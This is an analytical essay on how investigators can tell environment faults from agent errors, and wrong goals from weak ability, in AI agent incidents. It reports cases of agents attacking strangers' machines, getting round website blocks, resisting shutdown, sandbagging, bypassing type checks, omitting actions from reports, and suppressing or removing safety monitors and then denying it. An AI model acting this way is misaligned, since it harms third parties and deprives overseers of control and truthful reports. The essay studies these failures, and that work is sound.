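A fault in the environment, such as an open network, an untrue instruction, or a machine that shuts down mid-task, usually contributes to an agent's false belief. But the fault doesn't fully explain the agent's response, since computer systems go wrong all the time and a competent person who finds a file missing doesn't usually break into a stranger's server. Engineers may be tempted to blame the fault alone because it is easy to find in the logs and they can often repair it within a day.

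An investigator can tell an environment surprise from the agent's own error by asking whether a competent agent with the intended goal and the same information would have acted the same way. If so, the failure is an environment surprise. If not, the agent made an error, which may come from a wrong goal or a lack of ability.

The comparison has to use the intended goal, because almost any agent looks competent when judged by the goal it actually had. For example, a skilled player trying only to reach the end of a CoinRun level would also run past the coin. The comparison also has to use only the information the agent had, because hazards look obvious in hindsight.

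The hardest part to settle is what the agent should have known, because competent agents look for information they don't have. Suppose the agent in the database story had read nothing that hinted at the redirected address. It could still have run one query, which would have returned thousands of real customers. If competent agents normally run such a query before they delete a database, the agent's ignorance was its own error. The comparison should therefore start when the agent could still have checked, not at the command that did the damage.

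### The haystack, the learner driver and the tide

Courts decide how careful people ought to be by imagining a reasonable person in the same position. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. When warned that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement and should not be liable for lacking a better one. The judges held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too vague to apply.

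In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal was just as strict with a learner driver who hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. She had done her best, but the court held her to the standard of a qualified driver.

This strictness is useful for diagnosing agent failures. A model that is too weak for its task has made a capability error even if it did as well as it could, and the remedy is a better model or an easier task. But the standard is much less settled than it is for driving, because people have driven cars for over a century and their expectations of AI agents may change with the next release.

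Courts make some allowance for people who have to act in a sudden emergency, but generally not if their own carelessness created it. The allowance also does little to help someone who had hours to think.

Other rules deal with events that come between a person's act and the harm. In the Australian case *Hallett* (1969), a man left his victim unconscious at the edge of the sea, and the victim drowned. The ordinary tide did not relieve the attacker of responsibility, though a freak wave might have. For an agent, a missing file is like the tide because files often go missing, while an exit command that doesn't work is closer to the freak wave.

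Courts use these rules to decide whether a later event excuses an earlier wrongdoer. An investigator doesn't need to excuse anyone, and can make the comparison with a competent agent separately at each step that led to the failure.

### Whom to compare the agent with

The competent agent is imaginary, so the investigator needs a stand-in, and the choice can decide the verdict.

The cheapest way to tell an agent's error from an environment surprise is to compare the agent with other models, but the result depends on which models are chosen. Anthropic gave eight of its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. That rate looks normal beside Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tried in 70%, but alarming beside Claude Mythos 5.1, which never did. If the comparison is always with the best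 model available, old environment surprises will be reclassified as agent errors whenever a better model comes out. Models from one developer may also share a blind spot, which would make their common mistakes look unavoidable.

Human experts don't share the models' habits, but they know things the models don't. Anthropic's July report said that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package, that this was no longer just an exercise. That seems right, but a human would also have known what year it was, while Mythos 5 took the correct date as proof of staging. Experts who know how a run ended will find the warning signs clearer than they were at the time, so reviewers should see the trace only up to the disputed action.

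A third option is to run the same model with the fault removed. This keeps the agent constant, but it tends to attribute the failure to the environment, because an agent that misbehaves only when something blocks its task will behave well in the run without the fault.

Finally, the investigator can rerun the same model with the fault still present. Anthropic reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained no unsanctioned actions. The exercise therefore didn't force the model to attack anyone. But the model may not have met the same obstacle in some of those 34 runs, and a few lucky runs can lead the investigator to underestimate how hard the situation was.

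I would want at least two of these comparisons before calling anything an environment surprise, preferably ones that err in opposite directions.

### Seven ordinary faults

Jha and colleagues, the Cornell researchers whose trial run got campus security involved, later studied faults systematically. They coined the term *accidental meltdown* for unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a benign error, when nobody has tried to provoke that behaviour. They ran agents in containers (self-contained software environments) and simulated seven such errors, each with a matching task that didn't contain the error.

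The main study tested four agent systems: Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent, OpenAI Codex and Claw Code. They ran on six OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20, though not every model ran in every system. A smaller pilot used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

The researchers sorted unsafe behaviour into 13 kinds. Agents searched unrelated files, used administrator rights to read protected ones, switched off the checks that confirm a website's identity, and reported successes they hadn't achieved. Some used a simulated email tool to ask strangers for the missing data.

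Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs contained two such behaviours on average. The table covers the 1,920 runs from the main study. The other 80 came from the pilot, and 53 of them contained at least one such behaviour.

| Fault | What the user asked for | Runs | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many requests to a website | Analysis of online data | 180 | 91.7% |
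| File that only an administrator can read | One value from the file | 180 | 89.4% |
| Missing local file | A short summary | 180 | 80.6% |
| No permission to read a file | A short summary | 180 | 80.0% |
| Missing web page | Analysis of online data | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page cut short | Details from the page | 180 | 14.4% |
| Missing software component | The result of running a script | 180 | 10.6% |

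By the competent-agent test, most of these failures are the agents' own errors. A competent assistant who can't find a file says so, perhaps after looking in the obvious places. The test is less clear for the two faults that involve permissions. The user had asked for the contents of the file, and the machine granted administrator rights without a password, so many human administrators would have used them. Jha and colleagues also counted some advice as unsafe, such as telling the user which command would loosen a file's permissions. A more lenient standard would lower the 65%, though it is hard to say by how much.

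The agents mentioned only about half of their medium- and high-severity behaviour in their final reports. Some of the rest was plans and failed attempts, which an agent might reasonably leave out. But the agents also omitted 41% of the unsafe actions they had successfully carried out. Surprises in the environment do little to excuse these omissions, since an agent that finds a file missing can still tell the user what it did about it.

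### What the matched runs prove

Unsafe behaviour was far rarer without the faults. Jha and colleagues applied the same scoring to 406 fault-free runs and found two unsafe behaviours of low severity, one of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in runs with a fault.

The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the difference can't be due to reckless agents happening to meet more broken pages. But the comparison includes only fault-free runs in which the agent succeeded, and the fault-free runs that the paper describes all used GPT-5. The paper's design implies 528 fault-free runs, so about 120 may have gone unscored. Even if all of those had been unsafe, the rate without faults would have been about 23%, still far below the rate with them. The Claude Code pilot had no fault-free runs.

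So the faults triggered the behaviour, but they don't explain why the agents responded as they did, because 703 of the runs with a fault contained no serious unsafe behaviour. Something about the agents must also matter, including the software around the model. When all four systems used GPT-5 and faced the same missing web page, Codex made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs, and none of the others made more than two. HAL was responsible for 83 cases of intrusive searching on the web, and Claw Code for none.

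Jha and colleagues suggest that developers have optimised agents to be helpful and finish tasks without teaching them how to recover from errors. This is plausible, but the matched runs can't test it because they varied the fault and not the training. There is a hint of support in the pilot, where the researchers used a mode in half of the runs that keeps Claude Code going until it reaches the user's goal. With this mode on, the number of medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 to 52.

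In one of those runs, the agent found that a website was blocked, so it stopped and noted the block. The persistence mode then prompted it to continue. The agent concluded that it "should try harder", got round the block and saved instructions for doing so where later sessions could find them. The data it was looking for had never existed. Blaming the missing page would ignore both the software's prompt to continue and how the agent chose to respond.

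To establish such an explanation, the investigator has to vary the factor it names. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. Its proposed standard is to restore the same agent to the same saved state and continue under a history that differs only in that factor. For the run above, that would mean restarting just after the agent stopped, with and without the prompt to continue. The restored state has to be faithful to the original, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed runs are fit for later analysis.

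A successful repair is weaker evidence of a failure's cause than it seems. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether the change they recommend makes the run succeed, acknowledges that an effective change may not address the earliest cause of the failure. Restoring the missing page would have made nearly all of the Cornell runs succeed, but agents can't count on every page being available.

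### A target that shut down on schedule

In one of Anthropic's hacking exercises, an internal research model had taken over 450 actions to attack its assigned machine when the machine disappeared. The exercise was set up to run each target for only 24 hours. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it could reach the internet through the exercise's own machines.

The model ran tests to find out whether this internet was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control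 script. It stopped after it recognised a real company's name.

Much of this failure came from the environment. The model didn't cause the shutdown, the open connection or the false instruction, and it had no approved way to give up, whereas a human contestant would have emailed the organisers. When Anthropic reran the task and offered the model a penalty-free exit when the target went down, it gave up within four turns every time. This is strong evidence that the lack of an exit was a necessary part of the cause.

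Up to this point, a competent agent might have done much the same. The false conclusion about the replica is harder to excuse. Fresh copies of the model had judged most of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, which suggests that the evidence alone doesn't explain why the model reached that conclusion in 75% of reruns. In another replay, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. That looks like the sort of motivated belief that Mythos 5 showed.

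The attack would have been questionable even if the model had been right about the replica. It thought the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, and many hacking competitions forbid attacking other contestants' machines. When asked about this later, the model wrote in one reply that it would not attack other participants' infrastructure, whatever its goal.

Anthropic repeated its nine-model comparison, which covers a single turn, from the moment when this model began to attack its neighbours.

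| Model | Held back before the attack | Stood down after seeing the company's name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 85% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 85% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 75% | about 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 38% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | about 22–27% | 0% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | near 0% | 0% |

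The last column comes from longer reruns that started where the research model had originally stopped. In July, Anthropic had cited that stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but the model's 5.5% rate in the reruns suggests that the stop was lucky.

These figures show that comparisons with other models can mislead. The research model's attack on its neighbours was a clear error by the standard of Opus 4.6 but normal by that of Opus 5, a newer model. If the majority of models set the standard, ignoring a real company's name would count as competent, which is absurd. A more likely explanation is that the models inherited a long record of attacks as though it were their own and continued it. I think the verdict should rest on the first column, where at least two models usually held back with the same information. The attack was therefore the agent's own error, even though the environment had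 led it to attack.

### An exit that did not work

Anthropic's fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made its own target machine unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was already using, which made the exercise impossible. It detected this and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the exit command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

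Between those attempts it kept looking for a solution. It first tried permitted ways of reaching the target, then found the same route to the internet that the research model used. It came across a stranger's machine with a password in a file and used the password to gain administrator access. It then collected more passwords and keys, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

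The conflicting address looks like a capability error, at least if the model could have checked which addresses were in use. The courts' rule on emergencies would give the model little excuse, because it created the emergency itself. After making the mistake, the model rightly tried to stop, but the exit was broken. The model did not cause that fault, and no competent agent could have expected it, so it is as clear an environment surprise as any in these incidents.

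It doesn't cover what the model did next, because an agent that cannot leave a task can still do nothing. The model could have repeated that the exercise was broken until its allowance ran out. In its reasoning, it never questioned whether it was authorised to attack the machines it had found, and it considered that they might belong to somebody else in only about 1% of its reasoning passages. In one of these, it wondered whether they were just random machines in the cloud. In 87% of all the reasoning passages, it treated the machines as part of the exercise, partly because they had all started at the same time.

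Unlike the research model, it never claimed to be in a simulation. When Anthropic asked what it was attacking, it answered 79% of the time that the systems were built for the exercise, and otherwise that they belonged to real participants. A competent agent might also have guessed at first that the systems were built for the exercise, because the instructions said it had no internet access and didn't say which systems were off limits. But it would probably have checked before reading somebody's personal information.

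Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, mainly because the model tried to abort. That seems fair as a judgement of the model's character, but Anthropic hasn't investigated the incident in the same depth and reports no reruns. It could repair the exit command and restart the model just after it broke the target. If the model left every time, as the research model did, the broken exit was necessary for everything that followed. Anthropic could also restart the model before it chose the address. If it made the same mistake nearly every time, something in the exercise may have led to the mistake.

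### When a mixed verdict is right

Almost every failure depends on both the agent and its surroundings, so dependence alone is a poor reason to call a verdict mixed. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual steps of a run to measure their effect on the outcome. Where several steps interact, it uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. One could apply the same formula to a fault $f$ and an agent's readiness to overstep $r$. If $v(S)$ is the rate of harm when only the conditions in $S$ are present, the fault's share is

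$$\phi_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{f\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{f,r\}) - v(\{r\})\big].$$

Suppose harm occurs only when both conditions are present, and then at a rate $p$. The formula gives each condition a share of $p/2$. It would split the blame equally whether the case involved a missing file or a broken exit command, because it measures what the harm depended on, not what anyone should have expected. Yet agents should be able to cope with missing files and can hardly be expected to plan for broken exits.

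A mixed verdict is right if the environment contained a fault that a competent agent could not be expected to allow for, and the agent then did something a competent agent would not have done. Most of the Cornell runs fail the first condition, so they are agent errors. The database story with the redirected address fails the second if no reasonable check would have revealed the change. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 meet both conditions, since neither had a working exit and both went on to attack strangers.

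A verdict of "mixed" means there are two things to repair, so it shouldn't be used to express doubt. If the investigator can't tell whether a competent agent would have noticed a fault, the verdict should be "undetermined", with a note of the rerun that would settle it. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to cover both the motives behind the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment conditions.

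Reruns can support a mixed verdict if the investigator corrects the environment and the agent's error separately. Anthropic has done roughly this for the research model. Adding an exit prevented the attack, though the model's habits of reasoning were unchanged. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real also made it back off every time, though the target was still gone and the internet still open. The experiments began at different points in the run, so they are not perfectly comparable, but either correction alone seems to have been enough. The mixed verdict for the early Opus 4.6 is provisional until somebody runs the equivalent tests.

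## Telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability

Once an investigator has decided that a failure was the agent's own error, they still have to determine whether the agent pursued the wrong goal or failed to reach the right one. Ruling out criminal law's categories of mistake may not be enough to show that the goal was wrong. None of those categories applies if the agent affected the target it meant to affect, by the route it planned, with no false belief about the facts. In such a case, a court would normally conclude that a defendant meant to do what he did.

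An AI agent that breaks a rule it has read has not necessarily learned a goal nobody wanted. It may have forgotten the rule, having read it a thousand actions earlier, or given one instruction too much weight relative to another. The legal categories cover neither case.

Elimination also works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and researchers keep finding new explanations for what models do. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers had planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but on closer study the model seemed to have mistaken the planted text for an attack by outsiders, which it had been trained to ignore. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a fairly innocent explanation. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson traced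 a deception by DeepSeek R1 to a cause few people would have thought of in advance, the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes two agents whose actions are identical. Each has to repay a friend and sends the money to an address containing "thompsom" instead of "thompson". The first agent has secret instructions to pay the wrong address. The second is doing its job normally, but the researchers have changed the spelling everywhere in its context. Ruling out a typing error in both cases would not show which agent meant to pay the wrong address.

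Classifying a failure as a "wrong goal" therefore requires positive evidence, in the form of predictions that hold if the agent has the suspected goal and fail if it only lacks ability.

### Four tests

| Question | Prediction if the goal is wrong | Prediction if ability is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the task when the suspected goal is not in play? | Yes | No |
| Does a clearer instruction remove the behaviour? | Often not, or only in the situation it covers | Yes, if the agent had misunderstood the request |
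| If the suspected goal and the intended one call for different actions, which does the agent follow? | The suspected goal | Neither reliably |
| Does the agent hide the result? | Perhaps, if it knows the principal would object | No, since it has nothing to hide |

Each test has exceptions, so a verdict needs support from several. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, studied six environments in which models behave in worrying ways. Nobody knows for certain why a model acted as it did, so the investigators judged explanations by whether independent experiments agreed. They first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then edited the environment to test them.

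### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so even a brief look around the file system counted as resistance. Each figure in the paper comes from 1,000 runs.

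| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request after it has finished the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

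The researchers rely mainly on the second test. The resistance stopped once they made the priority clear. Part of the improvement, though, came from another instruction in the new wording, which told the model to keep requesting the next problem. They added it because the model had sometimes issued no command at all, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown.

The last row of the table is arguably better evidence, because there the researchers didn't tell the model what to prioritize. They separated two goals that had led to the same behavior, finishing the problems and staying switched on. A model that valued staying on should have resisted after finishing too. The model's reasoning fits this result. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress.

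Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The model may also have doubted that the threat was real. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind also tested them and confirmed that they worked less well.

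A commenter on the study objected that an instruction can outweigh a motive without removing it. On this view, the model recognises that it can't finish its task if it is switched off. The same reasoning would favour many other things that people don't want, and nobody can write an instruction against each of them. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning about its current task explains everything they observed. Training might have given a model a general drive to stay on, but these experiments give no evidence for it.

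The reply's verdict seems right. The evidence points to a badly resolved conflict between two instructions, which is a capability error under the definitions used here. But the experiments don't entirely excuse the model's behavior. In the second row, it did something else first in 16% of runs, even though it had been told to comply in terms many users would think clear enough.

### When a clearer instruction proves little

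Clearer instructions are a popular test because they are easy to write, but people can overinterpret the result. Models that have learned an unwanted goal have usually also learned to follow instructions, so a plain prohibition may stop the behaviour whether the cause is a wrong goal or a lack of ability. The test is more informative when the behaviour continues. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking a software maintainer after 16 clarifications.

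An ongoing dispute of this kind concerns o3, which sometimes deliberately underperforms on a maths test when documents say that a high score will affect its deployment. One analysis concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of this behaviour. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* disagreed strongly, citing an earlier study that varied more features of the situation, including the consequences of a high score. If a model's score depends on those consequences even when the instructions are clear, confusion can't be the whole explanation.

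In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI compares how strategic and non-strategic factors affect misbehaviour. Strategic factors, such as whether humans are watching, should matter only to a model with something to gain or lose. Non-strategic factors include the clarity of the instructions. The two kinds had a comparable influence. The institute takes this as support for the view that the misbehaviour is partly genuine misalignment, but leaves open how to interpret it.

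Asking a model to examine its own behaviour is an even less certain test. In one task, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general. It often just wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the model had cheated out of poor judgement. But the model could also infer from the question that somebody might be checking for this kind of cheating, and a model that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it might stop for that reason.

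### Kimi and the type errors

The study of Kimi K2 Thinking's blocked commit combines several tests. The commit was blocked by a check for type errors, which are places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. The instructions required the model to fix these errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check.

The model's reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggest that it used workarounds to avoid effort. It used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, which fits that motive but doesn't by itself show whether the cause was a wrong goal or a lack of ability. A model that struggled with long repairs would also use fewer workarounds when there was less to repair.

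The model also fixed every error in some runs, so the job was not beyond it. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's and asked what should be done, it never answered that the errors should stay. If it had believed that it was not supposed to fix them, it should have given that answer at least some of the time. A useful further variation would keep all the errors but provide a tool that repairs them in one step. Both an agent that avoids work and one that finds long repairs difficult should use the tool, so telling them apart would require a second version with a few errors that are hard to understand but quick to correct. Only failures caused by avoiding long work should become less common in that version.

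The researchers also tested whether the model would hide its cheating. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would reveal it. The model never chose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, though a model that knew it had done wrong might be expected to.

This is weaker evidence of innocence than it sounds, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known it was disobeying but been unwilling to hide it. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking has a real disposition towards less effort, but it therefore expresses much less confidence that the model did not think it was going against the user's wishes.

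A fair summary for an incident report would be "wrong goal, mild, probably not knowing". The agent could fix the type errors and could tell that they needed fixing, so training it to fix them would probably achieve little.

### Several motives at once

When a failure has several causes, a test for one suspected goal may give the wrong result. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs, although nobody had asked it to.

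When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something dull, the warnings stopped. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, so ethics was a motive but not the only one. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together.

A further test separated ethics from financial interest by changing who would receive the email. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, but to a regulator in 23% and a reporter in 29%. If ethics had been its only motive, it should have told the regulator and the reporter at least as often as the board, so its decision apparently depended on who stood to lose money.

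Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden changed the rate only after the researchers had removed stronger motives, and then only slightly. A suspected goal may therefore be contributing even if removing it doesn't change the behaviour, because another goal may be strong enough to produce the behaviour on its own. The model's own explanations didn't help rank the motives either, because it endorsed many at once and the one it cited most often didn't have the largest effect.

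### What concealment adds

An agent that hides what it did probably knew that somebody would object. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents scores each one separately for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception*, what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the incidents involve both.

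That share can't be read as a rate, because the catalogue includes only incidents in which the agent clearly acted against the user's intention and excludes plain blunders. Apart from METR's own evaluation runs and two incidents that companies shared anonymously, 24 incidents come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. This probably reflects what Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, ranked the incidents within each level, and seven of them involved that same model.

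When an agent hides what it did, this suggests that it knew what it was doing, but is only indirect evidence that it had a wrong goal. It may hide a shortcut because it has learned to seek approval, or because it is pursuing the task it was given and expects a checker to stop it. A lack of concealment doesn't reliably show that the goal was right, either. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four hacking incidents but still judged the behaviour misaligned.

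Many reports fall somewhere between a lie and an honest report. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that skip the harder parts of a large task and then present the work as finished. When asked whether they completed all the instructions, they usually admit at once that they did not. This makes it unlikely that they simply can't recognise unfinished work, but it doesn't show that they were aware the work was unfinished when they wrote their reports.

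The essay calls this *apparent-success-seeking* and attributes it more to a jumble of learned habits than to one coherent goal. It leaves open how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. The evidence is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, so it gives little indication of how common the behaviour is. Still, the essay offers the most convincing description available of something between a wrong goal and a lack of ability.

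### Running the same task many times

Another approach is to check how consistent the failure is before considering motives. An agent with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a confused agent should go wrong in different directions.

Statisticians measure this with *bias* and *variance*. Let $y$ be the intended result and $X$ the result of one run, which varies from run to run. The bias is the distance between the average result, $\mathbb{E}[X]$, and $y$. The variance is the average squared distance between single results and their own average. Writing $X - y$ as $(X - \mathbb{E}[X]) + (\mathbb{E}[X] - y)$, squaring and averaging gives

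$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-y\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}[X])^2\big],$$

because the cross term averages to zero. In words, the squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose a developer asks two agents to delete the ten expired files in a folder, and runs each of them five times.

| | Files deleted in each run | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error | Share due to variance |
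|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 14, 15, 15, 15, 16 | 15 | 25 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 1.6% |
| Agent B | 3, 7, 10, 13, 17 | 10 | 0 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 100% |

The agents perform about equally badly, but something makes Agent A delete about five files too many in nearly every run, whereas Agent B's errors are erratic. These results depend heavily on the choice of measurement. The table shows only the number of files deleted, so an agent that deleted ten wrong files in every run would get a perfect score of zero.

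Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this idea to language models. They call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. They tested models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, normally running each question at least 30 times on the same model. For programming tasks, they recorded which unit tests the code passed in each run and compared this with passing every test.

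Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions, even among runs of the same question. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

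Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems do complex work, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested all date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. The later hacking incidents are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, since Mythos 5's reruns were consistent after very long runs.

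The distinction helps in choosing a repair. Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number but does not change the bias, so a vote among five reruns would help Agent B but not Agent A. Voting this way is not possible for actions that can't be undone and rerun, such as deleting a database.

### Consistent incapacity

The test's weak point is that it infers a wrong goal from consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues describe errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has most likely learned a false fact. Likewise, the test would give the same numbers whether Agent A is trying to empty the folder or misreads the date format in the same way on every run.

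Low consistency can also mislead. If each run is either right or wrong, and is wrong with probability $p$, the squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Variance therefore makes up $1-p$ of the error. Kimi K2 Thinking took its workaround in 13% of runs, so variance accounts for 87% of its error, and it would count as mostly incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once with an unannounced shutdown in 93% of runs, so variance accounts for only 7%, and it would count as consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The detailed studies reached nearly the opposite conclusions about the two models.

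Repeated runs are therefore a good first step, but they are not enough on their own. If the failure rarely recurs, the investigator can suspect a slip, but if it does recur, the investigator needs the four tests to find out why. For example, the investigator could ask Agent A to list the expired files without deleting anything. A correct list would rule out misread dates as the cause.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. It may be large in real training, and no number of reruns can separate the two gaps without knowledge of the training.

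### Four labels that people mix up

Reports on AI incidents often use several terms for unwanted but competent behaviour interchangeably. The terms describe different aspects of an incident, and more than one can apply to the same incident.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent learns a wrong goal that fits the reward as well as the intended one does. The reward itself may have been good, as it was for the coin in CoinRun. In *reward hacking*, the agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, for instance by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. The scoring is at fault, or at least open to abuse. A model that learns from such scoring may later try to satisfy checkers even when nobody is scoring it, and then both labels apply.

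The same hack can also have different causes in different models. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking was strategic in the most advanced models it studied but not in weaker ones. Even an advanced model's cheating may depend on how it interprets the situation. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated flagrantly on puzzles, and changing its prompt did little to stop it, but the cheating mostly stopped when its opponent was human. A model with a general goal of winning by any means should have kept cheating.

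An agent shows *excess persistence* if it pursues the goal it was given past the point where the principal would have wanted it to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for very long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and observed that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. *Knowing overreach*, the behaviour METR's catalogue records, also requires that the agent know it is overstepping. An agent that keeps trying passwords because it never considered whose account it was breaking into shows only excess persistence, whereas one that considered this and continued overreached knowingly.

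### Two monitors switched off

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are hard to label for this reason. In each, an agent doing ordinary programming inside the company weakened the system that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fuller account.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol to search a chat channel for material and not to post there. Later the monitor stalled. The agent first reasoned that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working for it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no human received its alerts, and the researcher was told only that no messages had been sent.

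In the second, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of a program's design from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the job on, it weakened this instruction to a requirement for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then read that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked directly whether the monitor was gone, the agent denied it.

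OpenAI said its AI agents disabled their own monitoring and suggested that this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company has not decided between that explanation and a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

In the Sol case, the first test counts against a lack of ability, because the agent had read the instruction correctly before it reversed itself. The test doesn't show why it reversed. An agent trying to obey every rule to the letter might do so, and so might one that preferred not to be watched. In the Astra case, the weakened instruction looks like the kind of loss that happens when a message is relayed several times. The new test fits that reading too, since an agent that copies a design without a monitor would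 also copy what the design implies. The false denial doesn't fit, unless the agent had lost track of what its helper did. Until someone explains that denial, "benign" seems a generous description.

OpenAI plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activations. One matched pair could keep the Astra task unchanged but replace the monitor with a tool that wouldn't interest a misbehaving agent, such as one that records running costs. If the agents remove the cost recorder as often as the monitor, they are copying too literally. If they remove the monitor more often, they are doing so at least partly because it is a monitor. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring off, and comparing what else was missing from those launches would also be informative.

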